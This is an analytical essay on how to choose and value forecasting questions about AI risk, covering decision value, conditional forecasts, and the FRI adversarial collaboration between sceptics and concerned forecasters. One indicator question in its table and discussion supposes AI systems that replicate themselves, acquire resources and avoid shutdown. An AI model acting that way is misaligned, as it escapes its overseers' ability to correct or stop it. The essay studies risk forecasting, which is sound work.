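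A regulator that only monitors still needs conditional forecasts. Unless someone has estimated that the risk is, say, 25% after a yes and 5% after a no, the regulator won't know what to do with the answer. Active Site collected such estimates in its follow-up survey. Forecasters said they would put the risk of a major outbreak caused by people at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found 25% of the AI group succeeding and 5% of the others. At a 50% success rate, they would put it at 1.3%. Conditional forecasts remain useful even when the forecast of the indicator turns out to be wrong, because people can use them to decide in advance how alarmed to be by each result.

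### One reader or many

A regulator that knows its threshold can calculate an answer's decision value, but a public platform has thousands of readers and doesn't know what most of them are deciding. Palmer and Richardson describe a 1966 result by Murphy that helps when users' decisions are unknown. If users face every possible ratio of cost to loss, the average value to them of a set of forecasts equals a standard measure of skill based on the Brier score.

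The same averaging works for a single question. If many readers each face a loss of 100, and the costs of their safeguards are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average decision value of an answer is 50 times the average squared change in the forecast. The indicator that moves the forecast from 15% to 25% or 5% is worth an average of 0.5. The one that moves it from 40% to 55% or 25% is worth an average of 1.125, although it is worthless to the regulator in the example.

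This is a reason for public platforms to choose questions by informativeness and for a single client to choose them by decision value. A platform that can't identify its readers' choices can still assume that a large change in the forecast will cross some reader's threshold for acting. But assuming that costs are evenly spread works poorly for catastrophes. People will pay for many precautions against a disaster with only a 1% chance of happening, so most of the relevant thresholds are near zero. A question that moves such a forecast from 1% to 3% could change more decisions than one that moves another forecast from 40% to 55%.

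Probabilities are also useful to more people than yes-or-no predictions are. Palmer and Richardson compared the two for rainfall in Europe in the summer of 2014. The single best weather forecast, which predicts either rain or no rain, was no more useful than historical averages to people whose precautions were very cheap or very expensive. Probabilities from many runs of the weather model helped a much wider range of people, because each could take precautions at a different probability of rain.

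### The complaint that AI forecasting serves no particular decision

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere argues that AI forecasting has mostly lost its connection to decisions. Sempere contrasts it with how someone might forecast before starting a company. That person would look up how often start-ups, and new businesses of any kind, succeed. They would also consider their friends' companies and their own record, and estimate the chance of getting through each step. They could then compare the likely income from the company with the income from staying in a job, and decide whether to resign.

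The opening questions of Metaculus's AI progress tournament covered the number of language-processing papers that researchers would post to a preprint server by 2030, the share of the American economy that software and information services would make up, and the amount of computing power a dollar would buy. These questions seem to Sempere to help readers build a general understanding of AI, but to have little bearing on any decision someone is about to make.

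Sempere finds it odd that platforms now publish probabilities separately from reports. Modern forecasting began as an effort to make American intelligence reports more useful, and officials used those reports to make decisions. In Sempere's experience, forecasters often do more good by studying a subject in depth and writing a report that includes predictions.

Sempere's suggested replacements include whether a particular line of AI safety research will succeed, whether funders will renew their grants to particular safety organisations, and how Open Philanthropy, a large funder, will later judge its own AI safety grants. Sempere concedes these may be worse as forecasting questions. A funder's opinion of its past grants is harder to score than the price of a computer chip. These questions would also take more work to forecast. According to *The near term potential of AI forecasting*, valuable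 questions tend to be hard and need something closer to a research project than the few hours most public forecasters spend.

The complaint is more convincing about how people choose questions than about the questions themselves, because a question that doesn't affect one reader's decisions may matter a lot to another. The price of computing power is background information to most people, but a company deciding whether to sign a five-year contract for chips would want to know it. The tournament's questions weren't chosen with that decision in mind, so the forecasts would help the company only by luck.

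A rough estimate of the value of Metaculus's questions, made with donors in mind, shows how much depends on that luck. The rater scored a random sample of 200 questions from 0 to 4 for how directly they would affect decisions, from 1 to 4 for how well they suited forecasters, and up to 5 for scope, which ranged from one detail of a single organisation to matters affecting many nations. The rater then multiplied the three scores, and ten questions reached the maximum of 80. The rater assumed that good forecasts on each of those ten were worth $2,000 a year, scaled the result up to the 1,818 questions on the site with more than ten forecasts, and added an allowance for the less valuable ones. The total was about $225,000 a year.

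The total depends on the assumed value of $2,000 a question. At $200 a question, the same calculation gives about $22,500. The scores for decisions were also one person's guesses about what readers would do. One commenter suggested asking readers whether the forecasts had influenced their decisions, which would have been better evidence.

### What questions do besides guide a choice

The estimate also started an argument about how forecasts do good. Some readers thought it gave too much weight to whether anyone could influence the event. A chip buyer can't prevent a war over Taiwan, but might order early if the risk looked high. The regulator's formula already covers this case, because the action only has to reduce the loss to the person taking it.

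Other benefits are harder to fit into the formula. Questions can direct attention to a neglected subject or shape what researchers study next. An answer that wouldn't change a decision by itself can also make a later answer useful. For example, the regulator at 40% had an indicator that could move its forecast only to 55% or 25%. If a no were followed by another even-odds test that would move the forecast from 25% to 45% or 5%, the regulator would have a one-in-four chance of ending up below its threshold. It would save 5 in that case, so the two answers in sequence are worth 1.25 on average. A funder who rejected every question with no immediate effect on a choice would miss series like this.

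Platforms also train forecasters and help employers find good ones. This may be a large part of their value, but it is little help in choosing questions, because people can practise on almost any question that resolves. Encouraging the habit of checking bold claims against a public forecast is another good reason to run a platform, but it is only a weak reason to prefer one question over another.

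A forecast can also change the event it predicts. Suppose the regulator's risk of loss is 25% if it does nothing and zero if it buys the safeguard, and it buys the safeguard only if the published forecast is above 10%. If a forecaster publishes 25%, the regulator buys the safeguard and the loss never happens. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0625, worse than the perfect score of zero for a rival who said 0%. But if everyone had published 0%, the regulator would have done nothing and the risk would have been 25%. No published forecast can match the true probability, because any forecast above 10% makes it zero and any other forecast makes it 25%.

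Sempere lists this among the obstacles to forecasting AI risk. An organiser can avoid it by asking for the probability of the loss if the regulator does not act. That forecast stays at 25% whatever the regulator does, and it is the number the regulator needs. But nobody can score it if the regulator acts, so the organiser may have to rely on forecasters who have been accurate on other questions. This reliance is a real weakness, because *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* expresses doubt that the skill of superforecasters carries over fully to the AI questions most relevant to action.

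### Starting from a decision

A question writer who wants decision-relevant questions can begin with a person who has a choice to make, and find out what the options are, when the person must choose, and what they would do today. The writer then looks for the probability at which the person would switch. Few officials could name that number, but most could say whether they would still pay for a safeguard if the risk were 20%, 5% or 1%. An approximate range is enough. If every plausible answer to a proposed question would leave the forecast of the risk on the same side of that range, the writer can drop the question.

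The threshold for acting depends on the action, so two people in the same organisation may need different questions. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* divides a government decision into eight stages, from first noticing an issue, through monitoring it and alerting senior leaders, to making the final choice and implementing it. If monitoring a risk costs 0.1 and would catch the problem in time to prevent a loss of 100, an official should start monitoring once the chance of that loss exceeds 0.1%. If a law to prevent the same loss costs 10, a minister should wait until the chance exceeds 10%. A forecast that rises from 0.05% to 1% would therefore change the official's decision but not yet the minister's.

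Rating schemes are a quicker way to sort a long list of candidate questions. One approach scores each question on how likely an answer is to change a choice, how much is at stake in that choice, and how much later work could reuse the research relative to the resources it takes, then multiplies the scores. Multiplying the chance of a change by the gain from it is sound because decision value is the product of the two. In the regulator's case, the answer has a 50% chance of changing the choice, and the gain is 5 when it does, so the decision value is 2.5. But raters may score "how much is at stake" by the importance of the subject instead of by what a better choice would gain.

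*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2023, is a companion to Sempere's essay. It rates a very large number of questions from one to three stars for importance. It gives three stars to the amount of computation in the largest AI training run and to the share of labour that machines will automate. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan gets two stars, because Taiwan makes most of the chips used to train leading AI models. The list includes several questions on computer hardware and on the inputs to a well-known model of AI timelines because the answers would improve that model. These reasons have more to do with informativeness than with any particular decision.

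One question in the list does describe an action that a funder could take. An organisation receives $50 million to help researchers leave work on making AI more capable, and spends $5 million a year. Forecasters would estimate how many researchers would leave by 2034 because of the programme. A funder considering such a grant could compare the answer directly with the cost, yet the question received one star. The raters may have thought the programme unpromising or its effect too small to matter, but the low rating shows that a question can bear directly on a decision and still be rated unimportant.

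The list is more helpful for assigning the work. It marks the three-star questions by whether they suit a forecasting tournament, a quick estimate from rough figures, a longer research project or systematic data collection. Another mark covers questions that look like forecasting questions but would be too difficult to resolve. A funder can use these marks to avoid paying forecasters to guess at something a researcher could count. For example, the list marks the share of American patents for designs generated mainly by AI as a question for research and data collection.

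### Forecasts conditional on a policy

The most direct question for someone choosing a policy is how the outcome would differ with and without it. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes policy advice as two predictions, one about what is likely to happen and one about how an intervention would change it. Ordinary forecasting questions cover only the first prediction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study asked experts to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Under that assumption, the median expert put the risk of a major epidemic in 2028 at 1.25%, up from 0.3% without it. The experts then also assumed that AI companies had protected their models against users who try to get around the safeguards, and that the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. With both measures in place, the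 median fell to 0.4%.

A government could use these figures to estimate how many deaths the measures would prevent. If AI has reached the assumed ability, the measures take 0.85 percentage points off the risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, so they would prevent at least 850 expected deaths in that year. If there is a 20% chance that AI has reached that ability, and the measures do nothing otherwise, they would prevent at least 170. The government can then ask whether the measures are worth their cost, and whether a better forecast of AI's abilities would change its decision.

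Questions conditional on a policy can mislead if the writer doesn't account for why the policy is adopted. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or calm. Without screening, the chance of an epidemic is 2% in the dangerous world and 0.2% in the calm one, and screening halves both. The government can partly tell which world it is in, so it introduces screening 90% of the time in the dangerous world and 10% of the time in the calm one. The correct forecast of an epidemic is then 0.91% if the government introduces screening and 0.38% if it does not. A reader who took the difference to be the effect of screening would conclude that screening more than doubles the risk, when it actually halves it.

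The forecasters in this example were right to treat the announcement of screening as evidence that the government had seen something worrying. But to measure the policy's effect, the question writer has to remove that evidence. The Institute's study did part of this by fixing AI's abilities in advance. A writer could also tell forecasters to imagine that the government used a lottery to decide whether to require screening, so that its decision would not be evidence about the danger.

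### Questions that organisations have commissioned

Active Site is one of the clearest recent examples of an organisation seeking forecasts for its own use. In August 2025, while its trial was under way, it approached the Forecasting Research Institute for predictions of the results and a record, made in advance, of how different results would change people's estimates of biological risk. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people and went back to them with the results three months later. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

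By the regulator's test, that change matters only to someone who would act at 0.3% but not at 0.2%, which means the precaution would have to cost between 0.2% and 0.3% of the loss it prevents. Such precautions may exist, but Parry and colleagues don't identify one, and Active Site had already committed to the trial. The survey showed how surprising the result was, which helps when judging how much to learn from it. The survey was less helpful for any particular choice about biosecurity.

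In February 2026 the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting published forecasts on five AI subjects, including autonomous weapons and effects on work, and invited people to write advice based on them for a named political leader, in the four-page format that officials use. It received 29 entries, including one on India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market and another on British military doctrine on autonomous weapons. The organisers planned to help the best entrants reach decision-makers. The exercise produced concrete options, but the forecasts came first and entrants had to find decisions to suit them. A minister's office might have chosen different questions.

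Much of the work that organisations commission is confidential, so the public cases may not be typical. The Forecasting Research Institute says it has advised governments and AI companies but can share few details.

One way to test whether a forecast needs to be more precise is to check whether the advice based on it would change at other plausible probabilities. For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney brought together six professional forecasters and five policy experts to estimate the chance that the US government would lead the project that first builds a very advanced AI system. Their central forecast was 34%, with a 90% confidence interval from 11% to 61%. The report concludes that people working on AI policy should prepare for both a government project and private development. That advice would be sensible at 20% and at 50%, so a narrower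 interval would add little for anyone following it. It would be worth paying for only if someone could afford to prepare for just one of the two outcomes.

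## Uncertainty and discriminating power

Uncertainty alone doesn't make a forecasting question useful. The common advice to question writers to prefer uncertain questions rules out those that will almost certainly get the answer everyone expects, but it doesn't rule out a coin toss. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question, yet it would be useless in a forecasting tournament because no forecaster can predict it better than another.

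### Uncertainty that research can reduce

According to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), someone who does more research on a good question should expect to arrive at a different forecast. A fair coin toss fails this test because no amount of research will move the forecast from 50%. For a question about the price of bitcoin, a forecaster can work out a probability from the prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell later at a fixed price, but further work is unlikely to improve it much. A contested election is a better subject because interpreting polls and trends takes a lot of work.

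A forecaster can't know beforehand which way research will move the forecast, or they would move it at once. They can only expect that it will move. Suppose someone gives an election candidate a 50% chance, and a week's research would change that to either 70% or 30%, with equal probability. If p is the forecast before the research and r is the forecast after it, then

p × (1 − p) = average of r × (1 − r) + average of (r − p)²

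The left-hand side is the variance, a measure of uncertainty that corresponds to the Brier score. For the election, the equation is 0.25 = 0.21 + 0.04. Research removes 0.04, or 16% of the uncertainty, and the other 0.21 remains until officials count the votes. The forecaster can also expect the week's work to improve their Brier score by 0.04. For the coin, r is always 50%, so research removes no uncertainty.

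Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more knowledge would remove it and aleatory if it comes from chance. The boundary between the two depends partly on who is forecasting. An AI model's release date may seem almost random to the public but be nearly certain to the company's own staff.

A probability alone doesn't show how much of the uncertainty further work could remove. A forecast of 50% could rest on long experience of a random process or on almost no evidence. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from the American policy research centre CSET, recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a risk occurring. If the evidence is weak on both sides, more research may be worth funding.

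Some events are worth watching even though research can't help anyone forecast them. Bosse and colleagues advise against asking whether a magnitude 7 earthquake will happen by a certain date, because a forecaster can do little better than look up how often such earthquakes occur. But a severe earthquake in Taiwan could disrupt the supply of AI chips and change many forecasts about AI. An organiser could leave the earthquake question out of a forecasting contest and still ask forecasters how their forecasts of AI progress would change if such an earthquake happened.

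A forecast can also change without improving, since people often revise their beliefs after uninformative signals. Once the questions resolve, an organiser can compare the scores of quick and slow forecasts to check whether longer research helped.

### Moving thresholds and dates

Writers can make many questions more uncertain by changing a number or a date. Bosse and colleagues used language models to write their questions and told the models to aim for ones on which a reasonable forecast would lie between 5% and 95%, and ideally between 30% and 70%. For a question about a quantity, the models were to choose the threshold that made the answer most uncertain, even if it was not a round number. Two good forecasters should also be able to differ by 20 percentage points without either being obviously wrong.

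Deadlines work in the same way. If an event has a 20% chance of happening each year until it happens, its probability is 49% within three years and 89% within ten. A writer who wants roughly even odds would choose three years. Writers can easily misjudge a deadline, though. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved no.

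The most uncertain threshold isn't always the most informative one. Suppose a target has a 10% chance, and a writer wants to use the speed of AI progress next year as an indicator. Slow progress has a 50% chance, fast progress 40% and extreme progress 10%. The target's probability would be 5% after slow progress, 7.5% after fast progress and 45% after extreme progress.

If the writer puts the threshold between slow and fast, the question has a 50% chance of resolving yes. A yes would raise the target to 15% and a no would lower it to 5%, so the information value is 0.021 bits. If the writer puts the threshold between fast and extreme, the question has a 10% chance of resolving yes. But a yes would raise the target to 45% and a no would lower it to 6.1%, so the information value is 0.071 bits, more than three times as much.

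The even-odds threshold is usually better for comparing forecasters. To learn about the target, the writer needs to find where in the range the target's probability changes most. If forecasters have time, the writer can ask about both thresholds instead of choosing one.

### Keeping some unlikely questions

Strictly requiring forecasts to lie between 5% and 95% would exclude many of the most important questions about catastrophe, where even a small change in a low probability can justify a precaution.

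McCaslin and colleagues set a more flexible limit. They asked experts for indicators that were at least 10% likely, but let them assume that an earlier event in the chain had already happened. If the earlier event has a 10% chance, and the indicator has a 10% chance once that event has happened, the indicator's overall chance may be only about 1%.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the full account of the FRI project with 22 participants, lists "red flags" separately from informative questions. One red flag was a pair of escalating disasters by 2030, in which AI first kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage within three days, then causes a disaster at least ten times as large within three years. The median sceptic gave this a 0.25% chance, but would raise their forecast of existential catastrophe from AI from 0.1% to 1.3% if it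 happened. The question has almost no information value for that person, but the recorded forecast would help others judge how alarmed to be if the disasters did occur.

An organiser can limit the effort such questions take by including only a few and updating the forecasts perhaps once a year. Regular updates are especially important in AI, where something that looks very unlikely can happen within months.

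### How quickly uncertainty can expire

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI models can explore unfamiliar interactive environments, work out the goal and reach it. Before its launch, the test's developers wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that success would require new AI capabilities, including exploration, planning and memory. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a model that reaches the goal by a very long route gets little credit.

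When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but leading AI models scored under 1%. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

In March, a question about whether any model would pass 50% by the end of the year could have divided good forecasters. Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores were above 50%, so the question was settled by the end of November. A question with a threshold of 5% or 10%, chosen to bring the odds closer to even, would probably have been settled even sooner. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90% on the adapted setup but not on the standard one, so the rules for a question about that threshold would need to specify the setup.

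Organisers can collect quick forecasts just before a tournament opens and replace any question whose answer has become nearly certain. They can also ask about several thresholds, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, so that some answers stay uncertain even if progress is fast. Or they can ask when a model will first reach a given score, which remains uncertain until one does.

### Three meanings of discriminating power

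Organisers also want questions that discriminate. The word can mean three things, and a question can discriminate well in one sense and fail in another. Its answer may help to distinguish worlds in which the target comes true from worlds in which it does not, which is what information value measures. The question may separate good forecasters from poor ones. Or it may divide rival views, ideally so that the people who hold them agree more once they know the answer.

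A question about a contested local election can help distinguish careful forecasters from careless ones while revealing nothing about AI. Suppose a candidate's true chance of winning is 70%. A careful forecaster does the research and says 70%, while a careless one says 50%. The careful forecaster's Brier score will be better by 0.04 on average, but luck can easily outweigh a difference of that size on one question. Over about 84 independent questions like this, the average difference would be twice its standard error, a common measure of how much luck affects an average.

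The 2% indicator from the earlier examples was slightly more informative about its target than the even-odds indicator, but it is poor at separating forecasters. If the true chance is 2%, a careless forecaster who says 4% has given double the true risk, yet nearly always gets almost the same score as a careful one who says 2%. The careful forecaster's average lead is only 0.0004, and an organiser would need about 784 such questions to make that lead twice its standard error.

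Rivals may also predict an event very differently without thinking it matters to their main dispute. In the FRI project, the median participant who was concerned about AI gave an 80% chance that the US government would require tests of AI systems before deployment by 2030. The median sceptic gave 10%. The answer will show which group predicted US policy better, but the question had no information value about AI catastrophe for the median person in either group.

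### Value of discrimination

The value of discrimination is how much two forecasters disagree now, minus how much they can expect to disagree after learning the answer to a question. If it is positive, the answer should bring them closer on average, and if it is negative, further apart.

Suppose a sceptic gives the target a 10% chance and a worried forecaster gives it 30%. Both think an indicator has a 50% chance of resolving yes. A yes would raise their forecasts to 15% and 35%, and a no would lower them to 5% and 25%. Both would learn something from the answer: the indicator's information value is 0.021 bits for the sceptic and 0.009 bits for the worried forecaster. But their forecasts stay 20 percentage points apart whatever the answer, so the value of discrimination, measured in points, is zero.

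Two people with consistent forecasts can expect a question's answer to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely the possible answers are. If a person's forecasts are consistent, the average of their possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each answer is, equals their present one. So when two people agree on those likelihoods, the average of one's forecast minus the other's cannot change. The average size of the gap then stays the same if the same person's forecast is higher whatever the answer, and grows if an answer could reverse their order.

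Rosenberg and colleagues give an example in which one question almost ends a disagreement. Alice gives extinction from AI a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. They agree that extinction would be 90% likely if AI caused transformative economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it did not. They disagree mainly about whether that growth will happen, which Alice gives a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Once they know whether it happened, they will nearly agree about extinction.

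Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of percentage points. They add the divergence from the first forecast to the second and the divergence in the other direction. For two forecasts a and b, the sum is

D(a, b) = (a − b) × [log₂(a/(1 − a)) − log₂(b/(1 − b))]

The next step is to calculate D for the present forecasts, for the forecasts after a yes and for the forecasts after a no. If q is the probability of a yes, then

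Value of discrimination = D now − [q × D after yes + (1 − q) × D after no]

The two people may give the indicator different probabilities, so the formula needs a compromise between them. Rosenberg and colleagues multiply the two people's odds of a yes and take the square root. Someone at 10% has odds of 1/9 and someone at 50% has odds of 1, so their combined odds are 1/3 and q is 25%. (Their published values fit logarithms to base 10 instead of base 2, which changes the units but not the percentages.)

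On this scale, the sceptic and the worried forecaster in the first example disagree by 0.39 bits now and would disagree by 0.43 bits on average after the answer, about 10% more. The scale places 5% and 25% much further apart than 15% and 35%, although both gaps are 20 percentage points.

### An experiment with two opposed groups

The FRI project applied this measure to a real dispute. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that could change their minds. Rosenberg and Karger later presented the project in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025).

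In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 11 sceptics had all given less than a 1% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and knowledgeable generalist researchers, and the organisers expected them to give more than 10%. The target was an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

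The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31 hours. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. In these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for indicators that might change those views.

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that would each take about ten minutes to forecast, then developed a few of those into four questions that would each take about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was. The organisers calculated the probability of catastrophe after a no from the other numbers.

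The table shows the median share of maximum in each group for several of the highest-ranked questions, all resolving by 2030.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Will the median superforecaster give AI extinction by 2100 at least a 5% chance? | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Will top superforecasters give more than a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | 0.45% | 0.00% |
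| Will at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their forecasts of catastrophe? | 0.00% | 2.43% |
| Will two major powers be in a declared war for at least a year? | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| Will experts agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem? | 0.01% | 1.51% |
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 0.90% | 1.35% |

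The most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated such a change as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared. That makes these questions informative, but they give little help in deciding what to watch for, because they don't identify that evidence.

The shares are medians for the whole group, and people differed a lot. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each person's own best question, the median share was 9.5% for sceptics and 5.3% for concerned participants.

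### How much one question could close the gap

The replication question was the strongest near-term question for bringing the two groups' views closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs. The question's ten-minute and one-hour versions together were best for 49 pairs, while the next best question was best for only seven.

In the median pair for the one-hour version, the sceptic gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance and the concerned participant gave it 22.9%. The sceptic gave the replication finding a 15% chance and the concerned participant gave it 31.5%, which combine to 22.2%. If the question resolved yes, the sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise to 0.22% and the concerned participant's to 30.5%. If it resolved no, the sceptic's forecast would be just under 0.2% and the concerned participant's would fall to 19.4%.

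A yes would therefore widen the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, and a no would narrow it to about 19. Since both people think a no is more likely, they can expect the gap to narrow on average. The value of discrimination is 5.35% of their current disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to an expected gap of 21.48 points, but averaging the gaps directly gives about 21.7, an expected reduction of about one point.

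Most of the expected agreement comes from concerned participants becoming less worried if the answer is no. The median sceptic would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if the answer were yes, but put the chance of a yes at only 1%.

The question about alignment researchers changing their minds had the opposite effect. In its median pair, the concerned participant was at 30% and would move to 15% after a yes or 33.8% after a no, while the sceptic would not move. Both thought a no was more likely, so they could expect their disagreement to grow by about 10%. It was the most informative near-term question for the concerned group but among the worst for bringing the two groups together.

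The debate changed few minds. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, so even this small change had little to do with the other side's arguments.

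### Why the groups still disagreed

Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the groups' disagreement. In a final survey, each group summarised the other's best arguments much as the other group would have. The groups also had similar expectations about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

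The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed much more about what would follow, and how soon. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The groups gave similar chances of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. If much of the dispute is about timing after 2030, questions that resolve by 2030 can settle only a little of it.

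Concerned participants also gave more weight than sceptics did to theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it. The sceptics' records deserve some weight, but they may be a weak guide to 2100 because most research on forecasting skill covers geopolitical events no more than two years ahead.

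### Objections to the design

With only 11 people in each group, luck could easily have affected the rankings. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 from the participants, sometimes including the same person more than once. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. The sceptics' best question beat each of the others in about 75% of the samples, but much of the rest of their ranking was noise.

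The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the results don't show how most AI researchers or forecasters think. They also drew up their list of concerned participants partly from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because most sceptics were superforecasters while the concerned participants were experts, we can't separate the effect of people's views from that of their training.

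Some forecasts changed a lot with more thought. Concerned participants' median forecast of catastrophe if the escalating disasters question resolved yes was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17%, below where they had started, when they spent about an hour. By Bosse and colleagues' test, this was a good question because research changed the forecast, but nobody knows which forecast was better.

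Participants may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. Someone who expects dangerous AI might picture a system resisting a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture one that only technically meets the question's criteria. They could then seem to disagree about how to respond to one event when they are thinking of two. The replication question was open to this problem because it combined several abilities. A reader commenting on another copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that one of the question's criteria would take a team of human engineers to meet, and was much harder than the rest for leading models, which depend on specialised hardware.

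People did not always predict their own reactions well either. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet some lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers had begun to pay attention.

The organisers did not ask how participants would respond to several answers at once. A set of questions might close much more of the gap than the replication question's 5%, or the questions might overlap so much that the extra ones add almost nothing.

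## Early signposts and long-range targets

The sceptics and the concerned participants in the FRI project disagreed about the year 2100, but they looked for indicator questions that would resolve by 2030. These are signposts, which are indicator questions chosen because their answers will come soon enough to warn or guide people. Early answers are usually less informative about a distant target than later ones would be, so an organiser has to decide how much information to give up to get answers sooner.

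### The case for early answers

Organisers can score early questions within a few years. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 172 questions in 2022, and by 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of them. They cannot score its forecasts of extinction by 2100 until that year. Early scores help in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to trust only if skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones.

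Early answers also help forecasters correct their mistakes, a chance that someone who forecasts only events in 2100 never gets. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the slower trend in AI progress before 2024 and the faster trend that followed, but the faster trend continued. Todd had also not fully appreciated that on some tests a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and then made more accurate forecasts.

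The third advantage is time to act. If a safeguard takes three years to put in place and the loss could come in 2035, an answer in 2031 is early enough but one in 2033 is too late. In the earlier regulator example, the answer was worth 2.5 because it came before the regulator had to choose. If it had a 40% chance of coming too late, regardless of what the answer was, it would be worth only 1.5.

### The case for asking about the distant event

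McCaslin and colleagues point out that every early indicator gets its relevance from the final outcome it helps forecast. In their climate example, the target is whether more than two billion people will die or be displaced by 2100, and one indicator is the average global temperature in 2040. Without a forecast of the target, nobody can calculate how informative the temperature would be.

Some decisions also depend directly on the long-range forecast. A funder deciding whether to train a generation of safety researchers needs at least a rough idea of the risk now, before the signposts resolve.

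An early measure can also diverge from the outcome it was meant to track. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. In 2025, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, expected AI to score 75% by 2030. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026 but had not yet had large effects on economic output or employment. Anyone using the score as a proxy for economic change would have thought that change was happening years earlier than expected.

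### Why distant questions are hard to run

Some late questions resolve yes only after the harm has occurred. One question in the conditional trees study is whether AI will unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and experts will judge the response ineffective. A yes might help prevent something worse, but it would come too late to prevent those deaths.

Prizes also stop working properly if the event changes what money is worth. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the prize is worth the same to the forecaster whatever happens. Suppose a tournament pays for good Brier scores. A forecaster gives an event probability p, and expects money to keep only a fraction w of its usual value if the event happens. The report q that maximises the expected value of the prize is

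q = p × w / (p × w + 1 − p)

A forecaster who gives transformative AI a 20% chance, and expects money to be worth a tenth as much afterwards, does best by reporting 2.4%. If the event is extinction, money would be worth nothing afterwards, so the best report is 0% whatever the forecaster believes. Many forecasters will report their real beliefs anyway, but the prize gives them no incentive to do so.

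People may also heed a warning and prevent the event, as the regulator did, and over a long period it becomes very hard to tell whether this happened. If AI has caused no catastrophe by 2100, historians may not know whether the worried forecasters of the 2020s were wrong or whether their warnings led governments to prevent one.

### Testing three kinds of signpost

A good signpost should change the forecast of the target and resolve early enough for someone to act. It should also be unlikely to become a goal for developers, because a company that aims at a milestone may reach it without the wider changes that normally come with it.

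An indicator can lose most of its information value when developers start pursuing it. In the earlier examples, the even-odds indicator raises the target's probability from 10% to 15% if the answer is yes and lowers it to 5% if the answer is no. If developers now pursue the milestone and reach it in 80% of the cases where they would otherwise have missed it, without affecting the target, a yes becomes 90% likely but raises the target's probability only to 10.6%. The indicator's information value falls from 0.021 bits to 0.003.

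Questions about benchmark scores resolve quickly, but developers want high scores, and the scores may be only weakly linked to the long-range target. One well-known bet is on whether a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. In the conditional trees study, superforecasters on average gave the answer to this question 0.27% of the maximum information value about extinction from AI, and concerned experts gave it 0.15%.

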